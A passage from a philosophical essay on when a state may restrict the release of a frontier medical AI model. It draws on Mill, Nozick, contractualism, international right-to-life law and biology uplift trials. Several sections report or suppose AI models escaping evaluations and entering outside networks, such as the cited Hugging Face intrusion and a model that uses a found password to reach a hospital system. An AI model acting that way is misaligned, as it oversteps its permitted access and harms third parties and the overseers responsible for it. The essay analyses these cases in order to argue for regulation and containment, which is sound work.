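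The hospital staff who used to write up the scans may lose their jobs too. They may have a claim against the hospital for notice or severance pay, but the developer never had a duty to ensure that hospitals kept needing their work.

It is uncertain how many people lose work in this way. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap is large, but it concerns young workers and, as the title indicates, does not amount to widespread displacement. Such a gap can open when employers hire fewer beginners, even if they dismiss nobody. The comparison alone also does not establish how much of the gap AI caused, or connect anyone's lost job to a particular model.

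Better evidence would help a legislature decide what to do, but it would not make the losses wrongs. A worker who could prove that she lost her job because of a particular model would still have no claim against its developer under the ordinary rules of competition.

Scale might eventually matter, though. Singer points out that people defend markets partly because they believe competition makes society as a whole better off. If AI displaced so many workers that most people ended up worse off, this defence would fail, and we would lose a main reason for leaving workers to bear such losses. The 19 per cent gap is nowhere near enough to show that. A legislature could still tax developers to pay for retraining without accusing them of wronging anyone.

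### Persuasion and defamation

Holmes gave the example of a person in authority who advises others not to employ a certain doctor. He thought people should to some extent be free to advise each other, but that it was commonly undesirable for a man to lose his business, so "a line has to be drawn". Suppose patients ask the medical model about a knee operation, it accurately tells them that the operation rarely works, and a local surgeon loses half her income. She has no claim to her patients' business, just as a candidate who loses an election because a model persuaded voters with honest arguments has no claim to their votes.

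These cases depend on the listeners being willing. CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a chapter of an American legal textbook, explains that consent to physical contact or entry onto land has a limited scope, and that fraud, mistake, duress or incapacity invalidates it. A similar test seems sensible for persuasion. A patient who asks about her knee has not agreed to let the developer steer her towards a clinic that pays it. If the model supports its advice with an invented study, she has not accepted it willingly in any sense that should protect the developer.

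Now suppose the model falsely tells patients that the surgeon lost her licence for operating while drunk. She may lose the same patients and income as before, but this time she probably has a claim, because people have a duty not to publish damaging falsehoods about others. Legal systems differ on how careless a publisher must be to be liable, and a court would have to decide whether the developer published the statement. The developer would have a much weaker excuse if it had ignored a complaint from the surgeon.

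Showing that someone has clearly been wronged does not determine what the remedy should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes primary rights from the remedial rights that arise when someone breaches them. The surgeon has a primary right not to be defamed, and if it is breached, she might obtain damages, a correction and an order to block the false claim. Withdrawing the whole model would do little more for her, and would take the model away from every other patient.

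### Entering a computer

While looking for data, a model finds a password and enters a hospital's network, but doesn't copy or damage anything. The hospital has lost little beyond the cost of checking its systems, but the developer running the model has crossed the perimeter because the hospital is entitled to decide who enters its network. The software firm, by contrast, was not wronged even though it lost its whole business.

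If the developer never told the model to enter the hospital's network, that may reduce its blame, and perhaps the damages it owes, but it doesn't give the developer a liberty to be there. The hospital can still insist that the developer get the model out and keep it out. Useful results would not create a liberty either. When OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI could not have justified the intrusion to Hugging Face by pointing to what it had learned from the evaluation. If a customer directs a model to break in, the customer crosses the perimeter, and the developer's share of the responsibility is a separate question.

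Consent can make the same act permissible. If a hospital hires the developer to test its appointments system, the model is allowed to break into that system. If the model then moves on to patients' records, it goes beyond what the hospital agreed to, and CALI notes that exceeding the scope of consent may lead to liability. The hospital's permission might be invalid if the developer obtained it by lying about what the model could do.

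### Protection against new laws

The perimeter does little to protect the developer from a legislature. Panichas gives the example of a driver who is at liberty to go at fifty miles an hour until the speed limit drops to forty-five. *Freedom of action*, an article on English law, describes liberties that existed only "in the silence of the law". Officials needed legal authority to interfere with them, so a minister who disliked the medical model could not simply have sent the police to seize it. But Parliament could restrict any liberty for any reason, as long as it did so clearly.

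To resist a statute, the developer would need an immunity, meaning that the legislature had no power to impose the duty. In *Rights and the Authority of Law*, a review of Hart's essays, Deigh draws on John Locke's work to reconstruct a natural right to liberty of this kind. A person has this right if nobody else has the power to impose duties on her and she has the power to take on obligations herself. An immunity this broad would rule out every new law she had not consented to. The theory allowed for government by supposing that people had given their rulers limited authority.

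A burden of justification on the state gives the developer a conditional immunity, because the legislature has no power to forbid the release until it gives sufficient reasons. A constitution can make this immunity legal, so that courts strike down statutes the legislature has failed to justify. If the immunity is only moral, an unjustified statute does not morally bind the developer, though the police may still enforce it.

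One could also interpret the burden more weakly, so that a legislature that gives no reasons acts wrongly but still changes what the developer must do. Someone can have a power without having permission to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a thief in England could once, in special circumstances, make a buyer the lawful owner of stolen goods, although he committed a wrong by selling them. But under this interpretation, a legislature could bind the developer even if it failed to justify its statute, which a burden of justification is supposed to prevent. The conditional immunity is therefore the better interpretation.

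The same reasoning applies to the hospital. If the legislature passes a statute that stops hospitals from suing developers after an intrusion, the hospital loses a claim it had, and it has as good a ground for demanding reasons as a developer that suddenly needs a licence. The presumption of liberty does not explain this very well, because the statute makes the hospital less secure but leaves it as free to act as before. The state should therefore bear the burden of justifying laws that remove people's protection as well as laws that restrict what they do.

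### How wide the perimeter should be

One could object that all of this assumes which duties belong in the perimeter, when people disagree about that. In the chapter that Sankaran and colleagues reprint, Dias concedes much of this. He describes the extent of the duty not to interfere as "a delicate decision of policy", which lawyers hide when they talk as if rights and duties had already settled it. Singer makes the point with Abraham Lincoln's story of a shepherd who drives a wolf away from a sheep. The sheep thanks him as its liberator, and the wolf denounces him as the destroyer of liberty. A displaced worker and a developer might similarly disagree about which of them a new law would free. Singer adds that Hohfeld demolished the older theories of rights and liberties, and that nobody has offered a satisfactory replacement.

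It is unclear what counts as interfering with a liberty. Spena (2011), in *The Strange Case of the Protective Perimeter*, argues that Hart's followers misunderstand interference when they say that a person can have a liberty without a claim to non-interference. In the case of the failed software firm, the answer depends on what the firm's liberty was. If it was a liberty to offer its software for sale, the developer never interfered, because the firm could still offer it. If it was a liberty to sell the software successfully, the developer did interfere, and the law allowed it.

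The objection is right that the perimeter cannot justify itself. Saying that developers do not wrong displaced workers because they have no duty to preserve jobs only describes the current law. But some parts of the perimeter are much less doubtful than others. A developer could hardly keep its weights secure if the law let people break into computers, and a country could hardly have markets if it banned companies from winning customers with better products.

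For cases in between, a legislature can look at why the existing duties stop where they do. The freedom to persuade relies partly on Brandeis's remedy of more speech, and critics would have less chance to answer a model that talks privately with millions of people and adapts its arguments to each person's fears. That would be a reason for a new duty, perhaps to tell users who is paying for the advice. A duty not to displace workers would be much harder to justify, because it would give current employees a claim over what hospitals may buy, and patients would wait longer or pay more for their scans.

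## Harm and risk to third parties

If a developer's own model breaks into a hospital's network, the protective perimeter covers the hospital. It is less clear what the perimeter requires of a developer who only makes it more likely that someone else will break in. Most of the harms Nora fears from the medical model are possible rather than certain, and in most of her scenarios another person would inflict them.

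### What the harm principle permits

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill allows society to use power over one of its members against his will only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good, physical or moral, is "not a sufficient warrant". The last chapter restates this harm principle as two maxims. The first is that people are not accountable to society for acts that concern only their own interests. The second is that they are accountable for acts "prejudicial to the interests of others", and that society may punish those acts if it thinks this is necessary to protect itself.

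Mill holds that only damage to others, or the probability of damage, can justify interference, but he warns that it does not always do so. Someone who succeeds in a competitive examination, for example, benefits from other people's wasted effort. Mill would give the losers no remedy unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force, because he thinks society gains when people can compete without worrying about such losses. A legislature that shows a model is harmful must therefore still show that restricting it is better than leaving it alone. In the earlier inequality R > F + m, the harm principle determines which reasons may count in R, but not how large R has to be.

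Mill also does not specify how probable the damage must be or what counts as harm. On a common definition, harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as her health, income or safety, while a wrong is a breach of a duty owed to her. The software firm that lost its customers was harmed but not wronged. Feinberg, who developed Mill's principle in *Harm to Others*, counted only setbacks that are also wrongs. A legislature that follows Feinberg must therefore identify, besides the damage, a duty that the developer would breach by releasing the model.

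In disputes about AI models, a third party is anyone a model affects who is neither its developer nor its user and has not consented. The developer does not wrong a hospital that consents to a security test, meaning that it freely permits the test and understands well enough what the test involves.

A user's consent doesn't bind third parties, because only the person to whom a duty is owed can waive it. Suppose a patient uploads her family's medical history to the model. She can give up her own confidentiality but not her brother's. Mill notes that the law does not hold people to agreements that violate the rights of third parties. The argument that adults should be free to accept the risks of a new tool therefore doesn't address the risks to third parties, however many users have agreed to the terms.

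### Poisons and other people's crimes

An intruder who turns the medical model against a hospital makes his own choice, so the developer may say that the intruder alone is responsible. Mill's discussion of poisons in the last chapter of *On Liberty* partly answers this. He preferred labels and a sales register to prohibition, and he explained the register with Jeremy Bentham's idea of "preappointed evidence", meaning evidence arranged in advance. Courts enforce some contracts only if the parties signed them before witnesses, which makes it hard to forge a contract later. Similarly, a druggist who records each sale, perhaps with a third person present, makes it hard to poison someone without detection, while honest buyers lose almost nothing. Mill gives the druggist these duties because of what his customers might do, without treating him as an accomplice to murder.

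Mill thought the state should not normally interfere with drunkenness, but he would have let it penalise a man for getting drunk after being convicted of violence while drunk. A legislature could likewise bar people convicted of computer intrusion from using the strongest models, without restricting anyone else's access.

Mill even accepted licences for public houses. He would have limited the trade, at least for drinking on the premises, to people of known or vouched-for respectability. The state could withdraw a licence if breaches of the peace kept happening because the keeper connived at them or was unable to prevent them. He opposed limiting the number of public houses to make drink harder to get. Using a hosted model resembles drinking on the premises, since the developer can watch what users do. Mill could therefore accept a licence that went to any developer with good controls over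 misuse and lapsed if intrusions kept coming from its service. He would object if a board used licences to keep the model scarce.

Like the poisons in Mill's example, frontier models have both useful and criminal uses, and a ban aimed at criminals also deprives everyone else. A developer who hosts a model can prevent misuse more easily than a druggist can, because the model can answer a doctor's question and refuse an intruder's, while arsenic works equally well for a rat-catcher and a murderer. Mill also thought that anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in, and a developer can sometimes see this in a user's requests.

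However, a label can warn of a danger only if somebody knows about it. A druggist knows that arsenic kills, but the developer of a new model may not know how much it would help an intruder. One user can also direct the same model at one hospital after another, whereas a dose of poison is used up. The register deters a murderer only by helping the police to find him, so it is little use against an intruder in a country that will not arrest him, or after a catastrophe that leaves no courts to try him.

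Perhaps the most important difference from poison is that some AI models can act on their own. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that chatbots mainly give people information, so their effects on society depend largely on human choices. Agentic systems, which carry out complex actions with little supervision, are a new kind of actor. A register can record that a buyer wants the medical model for research. Even if she is honest, that entry would not warn anyone that the model might enter a hospital's network while looking for data.

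Mill's precautions seem adequate for ordinary misuse of a hosted chatbot but much weaker for agents, open-weight models and catastrophic harms. Where they are weaker, a legislature has to decide how much risk a developer may impose on people who have not agreed to it.

### Nozick's dilemma about risk

Robert Nozick thought of rights as boundaries around people and their property. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked what to do about acts that only might cross a boundary. It would be absurd to forbid them all, since mining and running trains put passers-by at some risk, and no better to allow them all, since a man could then play Russian roulette on strangers if his gun had enough chambers to keep the risk low.

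One compromise is to forbid an act when its expected harm to someone (the probability of harm multiplied by its size) exceeds some limit, but Nozick could find no principled place to set that limit. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit could hardly be more than a penny's worth of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as a $5 million loss. A one-in-a-million risk of death is then an expected loss of $5, which is 500 times the limit, so the rule would forbid much of ordinary life.

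Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act:

- forbid it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody
- allow it if the actor compensates the people it actually harms
- allow it if the actor compensates everyone it puts at risk

Compensating only those harmed is the cheapest policy to administer, but it leaves people afraid. If someone told you that he might break your arm next month and would pay you in full if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. If he never broke it, you would get nothing for that fear. Some injuries also can't be compensated, and the actor might not have the money to pay for those that can. Compensating everyone at risk is fairer, but finding them all and pricing each risk would cost an enormous amount.

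Nozick also discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, and all gain the freedom to travel. Nozick points out that this bargain is unfair to children who die before they can impose any such risks themselves. The bargain is even less fair with frontier models, because a handful of companies impose the risk on billions of people who will never train a model. Defenders of release can point to the cures those people may receive, but that argument relies on benefits rather than on a mutual exchange of risks.

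Nozick's principle of compensation requires the people whom a ban makes safer to compensate those it disadvantages. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and losing his licence is a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars, so the people made safer might pay for his taxis. The principle does not cover a manufacturer who must give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones, because he is no worse off than people normally are.

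On this principle, a large developer that cannot release one model has no claim to compensation, since it can sell others. The patient with the rare disease has a better claim if the ban prevents her from using the only tool that could help her. The legislature might then owe her publicly funded treatment or supervised access to the model. If it would rather allow the model's release than pay for such measures, it presumably does not value the extra safety very highly. Its willingness to pay is a useful but unreliable test of the ban, because a poor country might refuse to pay for safety it badly needs.

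Nozick considered the objection that a legislature with a right to forbid the release owes nobody compensation, while one without that right may not forbid the release even if it pays. He replied that a right to forbid an act could be conditional on paying compensation. He used this principle to argue that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, contends that this argument fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, an existing legislature can still ask whether its ban unfairly disadvantages anyone.

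### Judging risk before or after the outcome

Contractualists assess risk by considering the objections that individuals could make. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. He compares one person's complaint with another's and does not add complaints together. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) repeats Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker in a television transmitter room who is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes and upset millions of viewers. The rescuers should help Jones because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

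The strength of a person's complaint is harder to judge when they will probably not be harmed. *Ex ante* contractualists judge an act by each person's prospects beforehand, so they give almost no weight to a complaint about a one-in-a-million risk of death. *Ex post* contractualists consider who will be harmed, and how badly, once the outcome is known. If it is certain that someone will die, they give that person's complaint full weight, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

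Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes a case that favours judging beforehand. A vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease but give each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. About a hundred children would probably die. But the vaccine is a good bet for every child, and most people would want to go ahead. An *ex post* contractualist seems committed to refusing, because it is practically certain that some child will die and so have a complaint.

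Another of Francis's cases supports the opposite conclusion. A lottery will pick 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die, and you can save either those 800 or a Californian called Ted. Each New Yorker faces only a one-in-ten-thousand risk and Ted faces certain death, so an *ex ante* contractualist saves Ted. Francis considers this plainly wrong. Johann Frick, who defends the *ex ante* view, responds that complaints are only one part of morality, and that the effects on people's wellbeing can outweigh Ted's complaint and justify saving the 800. But if wellbeing already gives the right answer in such cases, as Francis argues, it is unclear why we need the complaints.

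Steuwer defends a version of the *ex ante* view that avoids some of these results. He imagines a dust cloud that will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, the one with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who she is, but her fate is already fixed, so Steuwer gives her a full complaint against certain death. Similarly, if releasing the medical model would lead intruders to hospitals that already have a particular flaw, some patients there may already face near-certain death, even though the risk looks small for everyone. Steuwer would not extend this reasoning to victims whom a genuinely random process has yet to select, such as the 800 New Yorkers.

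*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualists also cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should judge risk *ex post*, because judging it *ex ante* has implications that they would find very hard to accept. But how well the *ex post* view works depends on whether deaths occur separately or all at once.

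### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose that releasing a model exposes each of the world's 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

This number is compatible with two very different releases. If the model helps many intruders attack many hospitals, each person's fate may be independent of everyone else's, in which case between 7,600 and 8,400 people will almost certainly die. But the model might instead have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, and otherwise cause no deaths.

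Someone who counts only expected deaths treats the two releases alike. So does an *ex ante* contractualist, because each person faces the same risk either way. If the model would certainly save the patient with the rare disease, her complaint against withholding it is far stronger than any one person's complaint against a one-in-a-million risk. On a strict *ex ante* view, the developer should therefore release the model in both cases, even though about 8,000 other people will die in the independent case.

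*Ex post* contractualists who discount for probability treat the two releases differently. They rank people by how badly they end up and ask how likely the person in each position is to die. Steuwer illustrates this with two cases in which each of 40 million Californians has a one-in-forty-million risk of death, so the expected toll is one. In *Guns*, the risks are independent, so the worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, has a 63 per cent chance of dying, and the second worst-off has a 26 per cent chance. In *Gas*, a chemical reaction kills either everyone or no one, so even the worst-off Californian has only a one-in-forty-million chance of dying.

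If 8 billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, at least 7,600 of them will almost certainly die, and each of these worst-off people has a complaint of nearly full strength. If everyone instead lives or dies together, nobody's complaint is more than one-millionth as strong as a complaint against certain death. The *ex post* contractualist would therefore block the release with independent risks but might allow the one that could kill everybody. If the shared risk were one in ten thousand, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths, compared with 8,000 in the independent case, but the strongest complaint would still be only one ten-thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death.

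One can avoid this by refusing to discount complaints for improbability at all. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, works with an *ex post* contractualism of this kind, on which a possible victim's complaint is "I will die", however small the chance. Both releases then face complaints of full strength, but so would almost everything else. Francis notes that American drivers cause roughly one fatal injury in every ten million trips, and nobody thinks it wrong to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital.

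Zameska still denies that equal expected losses always deserve equal treatment. Suppose you must either fire a revolver at a person with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may contain nobody to whom you would owe one. This distinction does not seem to separate the two releases, because all 8 billion people exist in both cases.

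Francis proposes that a small risk of death should always be relevant when it competes with certain death, because each person still stands to lose her life. He compares a one-in-ten-thousand chance that 8 million New Yorkers will all be killed with the certain deaths of 100 Texans. The standard *ex ante* and *ex post* views both favour saving the Texans, but Francis would protect the New Yorkers, whose expected death toll is 800. On his approach, the claims of 8 billion people seem to add up to the same total whether they would die separately or together, and no number of broken fingers could outweigh certain death.

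Nozick's forms of compensation also differ here. If the developer has to pay only those it harms, it pays about 8,000 families when the deaths are independent, but nobody when everyone dies, because there are no survivors to pay. Paying everyone at risk in advance would cost the same in both cases, $40 billion at the illustrative $5 per person.

| Approach | Independent deaths | Everyone dies or nobody does | Treated alike? |
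|---|---|---|---|
| Count expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 | Yes |
| *Ex ante* contractualism | Tiny complaints | Tiny complaints | Yes |
| *Ex post* contractualism with discounting | Thousands of nearly full complaints | Tiny complaints | No |
| *Ex post* contractualism without discounting | Full complaints | Full complaints | Yes |
| Treat small risks of death as relevant and add them up | 8,000 | 8,000 | Yes |
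| Compensate those harmed | Payment to about 8,000 families | No one left to pay | No |
| Compensate everyone at risk | $40 billion | $40 billion | Yes |

There are good reasons to consider the shared risk worse, contrary to what the discounting view implies. If people die at different times, a legislature may notice after the first few hundred deaths and recall a hosted model, so the toll could be well below 8,000. Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Human extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, a loss that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would consider far larger than 8 billion deaths. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that their position conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up small claims, whether one judges risk before or after the outcome. But one can accept that extinction allows no recovery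 without deciding what we owe to people who might never exist.

All these calculations take the one-in-a-million figure as given, although a new model has no record of past releases to supply one.

### Harm before release

Several incidents in 2026 involved harm to third parties that did not depend on a model being released or on anyone deciding to misuse it. The best known is the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which LawAI traces to models that escaped an internal OpenAI evaluation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached outside organisations during testing.

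Hugging Face was a third party in the sense defined earlier, since it was not testing the model and had not agreed to be a target. There was no customer, so the usual defence that a customer made his own choice does not apply, and Mill's druggist is the wrong comparison. A closer one is the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded his neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the judges held him liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

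If models can intrude on other people's systems during testing, a developer's duties to third parties have to start before release. Requiring developers to contain their tests should be easier to justify than requiring a licence for release. Containment takes some of the developer's time and money, but it takes nothing from users, who do not have the model yet, and it protects organisations that get no direct benefit from the evaluation.

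Developers and legislators learn what a model can do by testing it. A containment rule strict enough to stop most testing would put outsiders at a disadvantage, because everyone would know less about the model when the developer applies to release it. A legislature should therefore require secure testing rather than discourage testing.

The incidents are weaker evidence for broader restrictions. They show that some models can break into real organisations without being told to, but not that releasing the medical model would cause a catastrophe, or even that its users would do more damage than its testers. Nora could reasonably raise her estimate after reading about them. Tom could reply that the developers learned of the breaches and can now contain their tests better.

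### A duty to regulate under the right to life

So far the question has been whether a state *may* restrict a model to protect third parties. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already *requires* states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Under the right to life, states must take positive steps to protect people's lives as well as refrain from killing them.
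2. Under the precautionary principle, states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay could have irreversible consequences.
3. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so it applies to AI as well as to the environment.
4. Experts generally agree that the risk of extinction from AI is above zero, though they disagree about its size.
5. Existing rules deal with matters such as privacy, consumer safety and cybersecurity, but not with extinction.
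6. Therefore states have a duty to regulate AI so as to reduce that risk.

If this is right, a legislature that votes down the licensing bill owes people reasons for leaving them exposed to the risk, and it is not enough to say that nobody proved the model dangerous. This would help Nora. Under the coercion model of public justification, she had no veto over a release, but she could now present the state's inaction as a possible breach of her rights.

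The third premise is disputable. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal content of the precautionary principle. A government could accept the principle in environmental treaties but deny that it binds states in other areas.

Courts have also usually required more than a nonzero risk before finding that a state failed to protect life. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a case in which the police had not prevented a killing, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person. The risk of extinction from AI is not specific to any identified person, and few people would call it immediate. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) supports the argument better. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed people living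 nearby, and it held that states must regulate dangerous activities. But an expert report had warned the authorities about methane at that tip two years before the explosion. A legislature has no comparable report on the medical model, although a failed test could become one.

The fourth premise is too weak to support much on its own. Almost every technology has a nonzero chance of contributing to a disaster, so a duty based on that alone would cover nearly all of them. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but those researchers may still have thought it very unlikely. The argument would be much stronger if it required a minimum level of evidence, such as a plausible account of how a particular kind of model could cause mass death.

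The right to life can also count against a restriction. If the medical model would save patients who will otherwise die, delaying it also puts lives at risk, and these patients are easier to identify than the victims of a possible catastrophe. The state cannot fulfil its duty to Nora by ignoring its duty to them. Extinction would be irreversible and would kill the patients as well, but each patient's death is also irreversible. Whether to wait depends on how probable the catastrophe is and how much the delay would reduce that probability.

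Even if states have this duty, they still have to choose how to meet it. A state might try compulsory tests, a licence, or an agreement with other states. An agreement could help because a strict law in one country achieves little if developers elsewhere release the same capabilities. Rules for keeping tests contained would be a sensible place to start, because they protect outsiders without delaying the patient's access to a model that is ready for her to use.

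## Who must show what when the evidence is uncertain

Whether a patient should have to wait for the medical model depends partly on how likely its release is to cause a disaster. Nobody can estimate that probability precisely, but a rough estimate is sometimes enough. Let p be the probability that the release causes a disaster, H the size of the harm, and B the benefit of the release. If only expected gains and losses matter, release is worthwhile when:

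p × H < B

Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of harm and releasing the model would bring $1 billion of benefits. Release is then worthwhile if the probability that it causes the disaster is below 1 per cent.

### When the burden decides the outcome

Under a permissive default, the restricter has to show that p is above 1 per cent, while under a precautionary default, the developer has to show that it is below 1 per cent. The table gives the outcome for three ranges of p that the evidence might support.

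| Range of p | Permissive default | Precautionary default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5% | Release | Release |
| 0.2 to 3% | Release | Withhold |
| 2 to 5% | Withhold | Withhold |

The burden matters only for the range of 0.2 to 3 per cent, because only that range includes the threshold. Withholding the model by default gives up a net gain of $800 million if p is really 0.2 per cent, while releasing it by default means an expected net loss of $2 billion if p is really 3 per cent.

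One could try to do without a default by averaging over the range. Someone who considers every value between 0.2 and 3 per cent equally likely gets an average of 1.6 per cent, and so would withhold the model. A second person might think that p is as likely to be between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent as between 1 and 2 per cent, since each range covers a doubling. Her average is about 1.03 per cent, so she would also withhold the model. But if the benefit were $1.1 billion, she would release it and the first person would not. If the evidence supports only the range, it cannot show which of them is right, and a legislature needs some other way to decide.

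Published estimates of AI risk seldom concern a single release. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds and counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it caused losses above $100 billion or more than a million deaths. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21 per cent chance of causing such a harm by 2030, or 12 per cent if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also did not ask how much any one model contributes. The medical model's release would be just above the 1 per cent threshold if the model accounted for a twentieth of the 21 per cent, but far below it if the model accounted for a hundredth.

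### A trial that leaves both sides short

One experiment shows how evidence can leave the question unresolved. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives novices an uplift, meaning an improvement over what they could do without it. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

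The researchers had committed to judging the trial by completion of three core tasks, its primary endpoint. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed them. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial couldn't establish much with so few successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, with the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

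They then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. This analysis was post hoc (they chose it after seeing how few people had finished), so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint. It estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose a statute requires 95 per cent confidence. Whichever side bears the burden of proof would then lose, because the interval includes values below 1 and above 2. The restricter could not show that AI helps novices at all, and the developer could not show that AI does not double a novice's chances.

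Both sides could win under a weaker standard. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI provides some uplift, so the restricter succeeds if it only has to show that uplift is more likely than not. Assuming a roughly log-normal distribution, the interval implies a probability of only about 13 per cent that AI doubles novices' chances, so the developer succeeds if it only has to show that a doubling is unlikely. These findings are compatible, since AI may well help novices without doubling their chances. A statute has to specify how much uplift is too much, or a judge could find that both parties have proved their case.

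The result also depends on the choice of test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models, mostly of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A restricter who had to show a doubling would succeed with this study, but answering questions about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. The laboratory trial is closer to what a legislature wants to know, though it also left out steps such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

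Trials also go out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Hong and colleagues' data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for one of the core tasks, but only 12 completed it. A lack of manual skill therefore seemed to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate at the manual stage may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, and many of the failures probably began with bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a developer could hardly use the trial to show that a 2026 model is harmless.

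Even a conclusive trial would establish only an uplift in the laboratory, not how much that uplift raises the risk of a disaster. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts and virologists, how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median fell to 0.2 per cent. Their median was 0.7 per cent for a scenario in which a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

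Expert judgement is not a reliable substitute for the missing evidence. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. But experts have also underestimated AI. In another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought no AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

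### Which error is worse

If the evidence is inconclusive, a legislature needs a reason to place the burden on one side. It could consider which error is worse, which error can be reversed, who holds the information, and who can afford to produce the proof. The answers for the medical model may differ depending on whether the developer hosts it or publishes the weights.

The threshold already reflects the fact that a wrongful release could cost $100 billion and a wrongful refusal $1 billion. Because H is a hundred times B, the developer needs p to be below 1 per cent instead of 50 per cent. If the legislature also gives the developer the burden because the disaster would be so large, it may count the same fact twice. The relative cost of errors is mainly a reason for choosing a standard of proof, as in *Addington*, and only indirectly a reason for choosing who has to meet it.

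The potential damage also differs between the two kinds of release. Suppose the developer of a hosted model could detect an attack and cut off the intruders before they did more than a tenth of the damage. H falls to $10 billion and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. The whole range of 0.2 to 3 per cent is then below the threshold, so hosted release is worthwhile under either default. With open weights, the threshold stays at 1 per cent, so the outcome still depends on who bears the burden of justification. Open weights may also bring larger benefits, because hospitals can adapt them and keep patients' records in-house, but even if B doubled, the threshold would be 2 per cent, still within the range.

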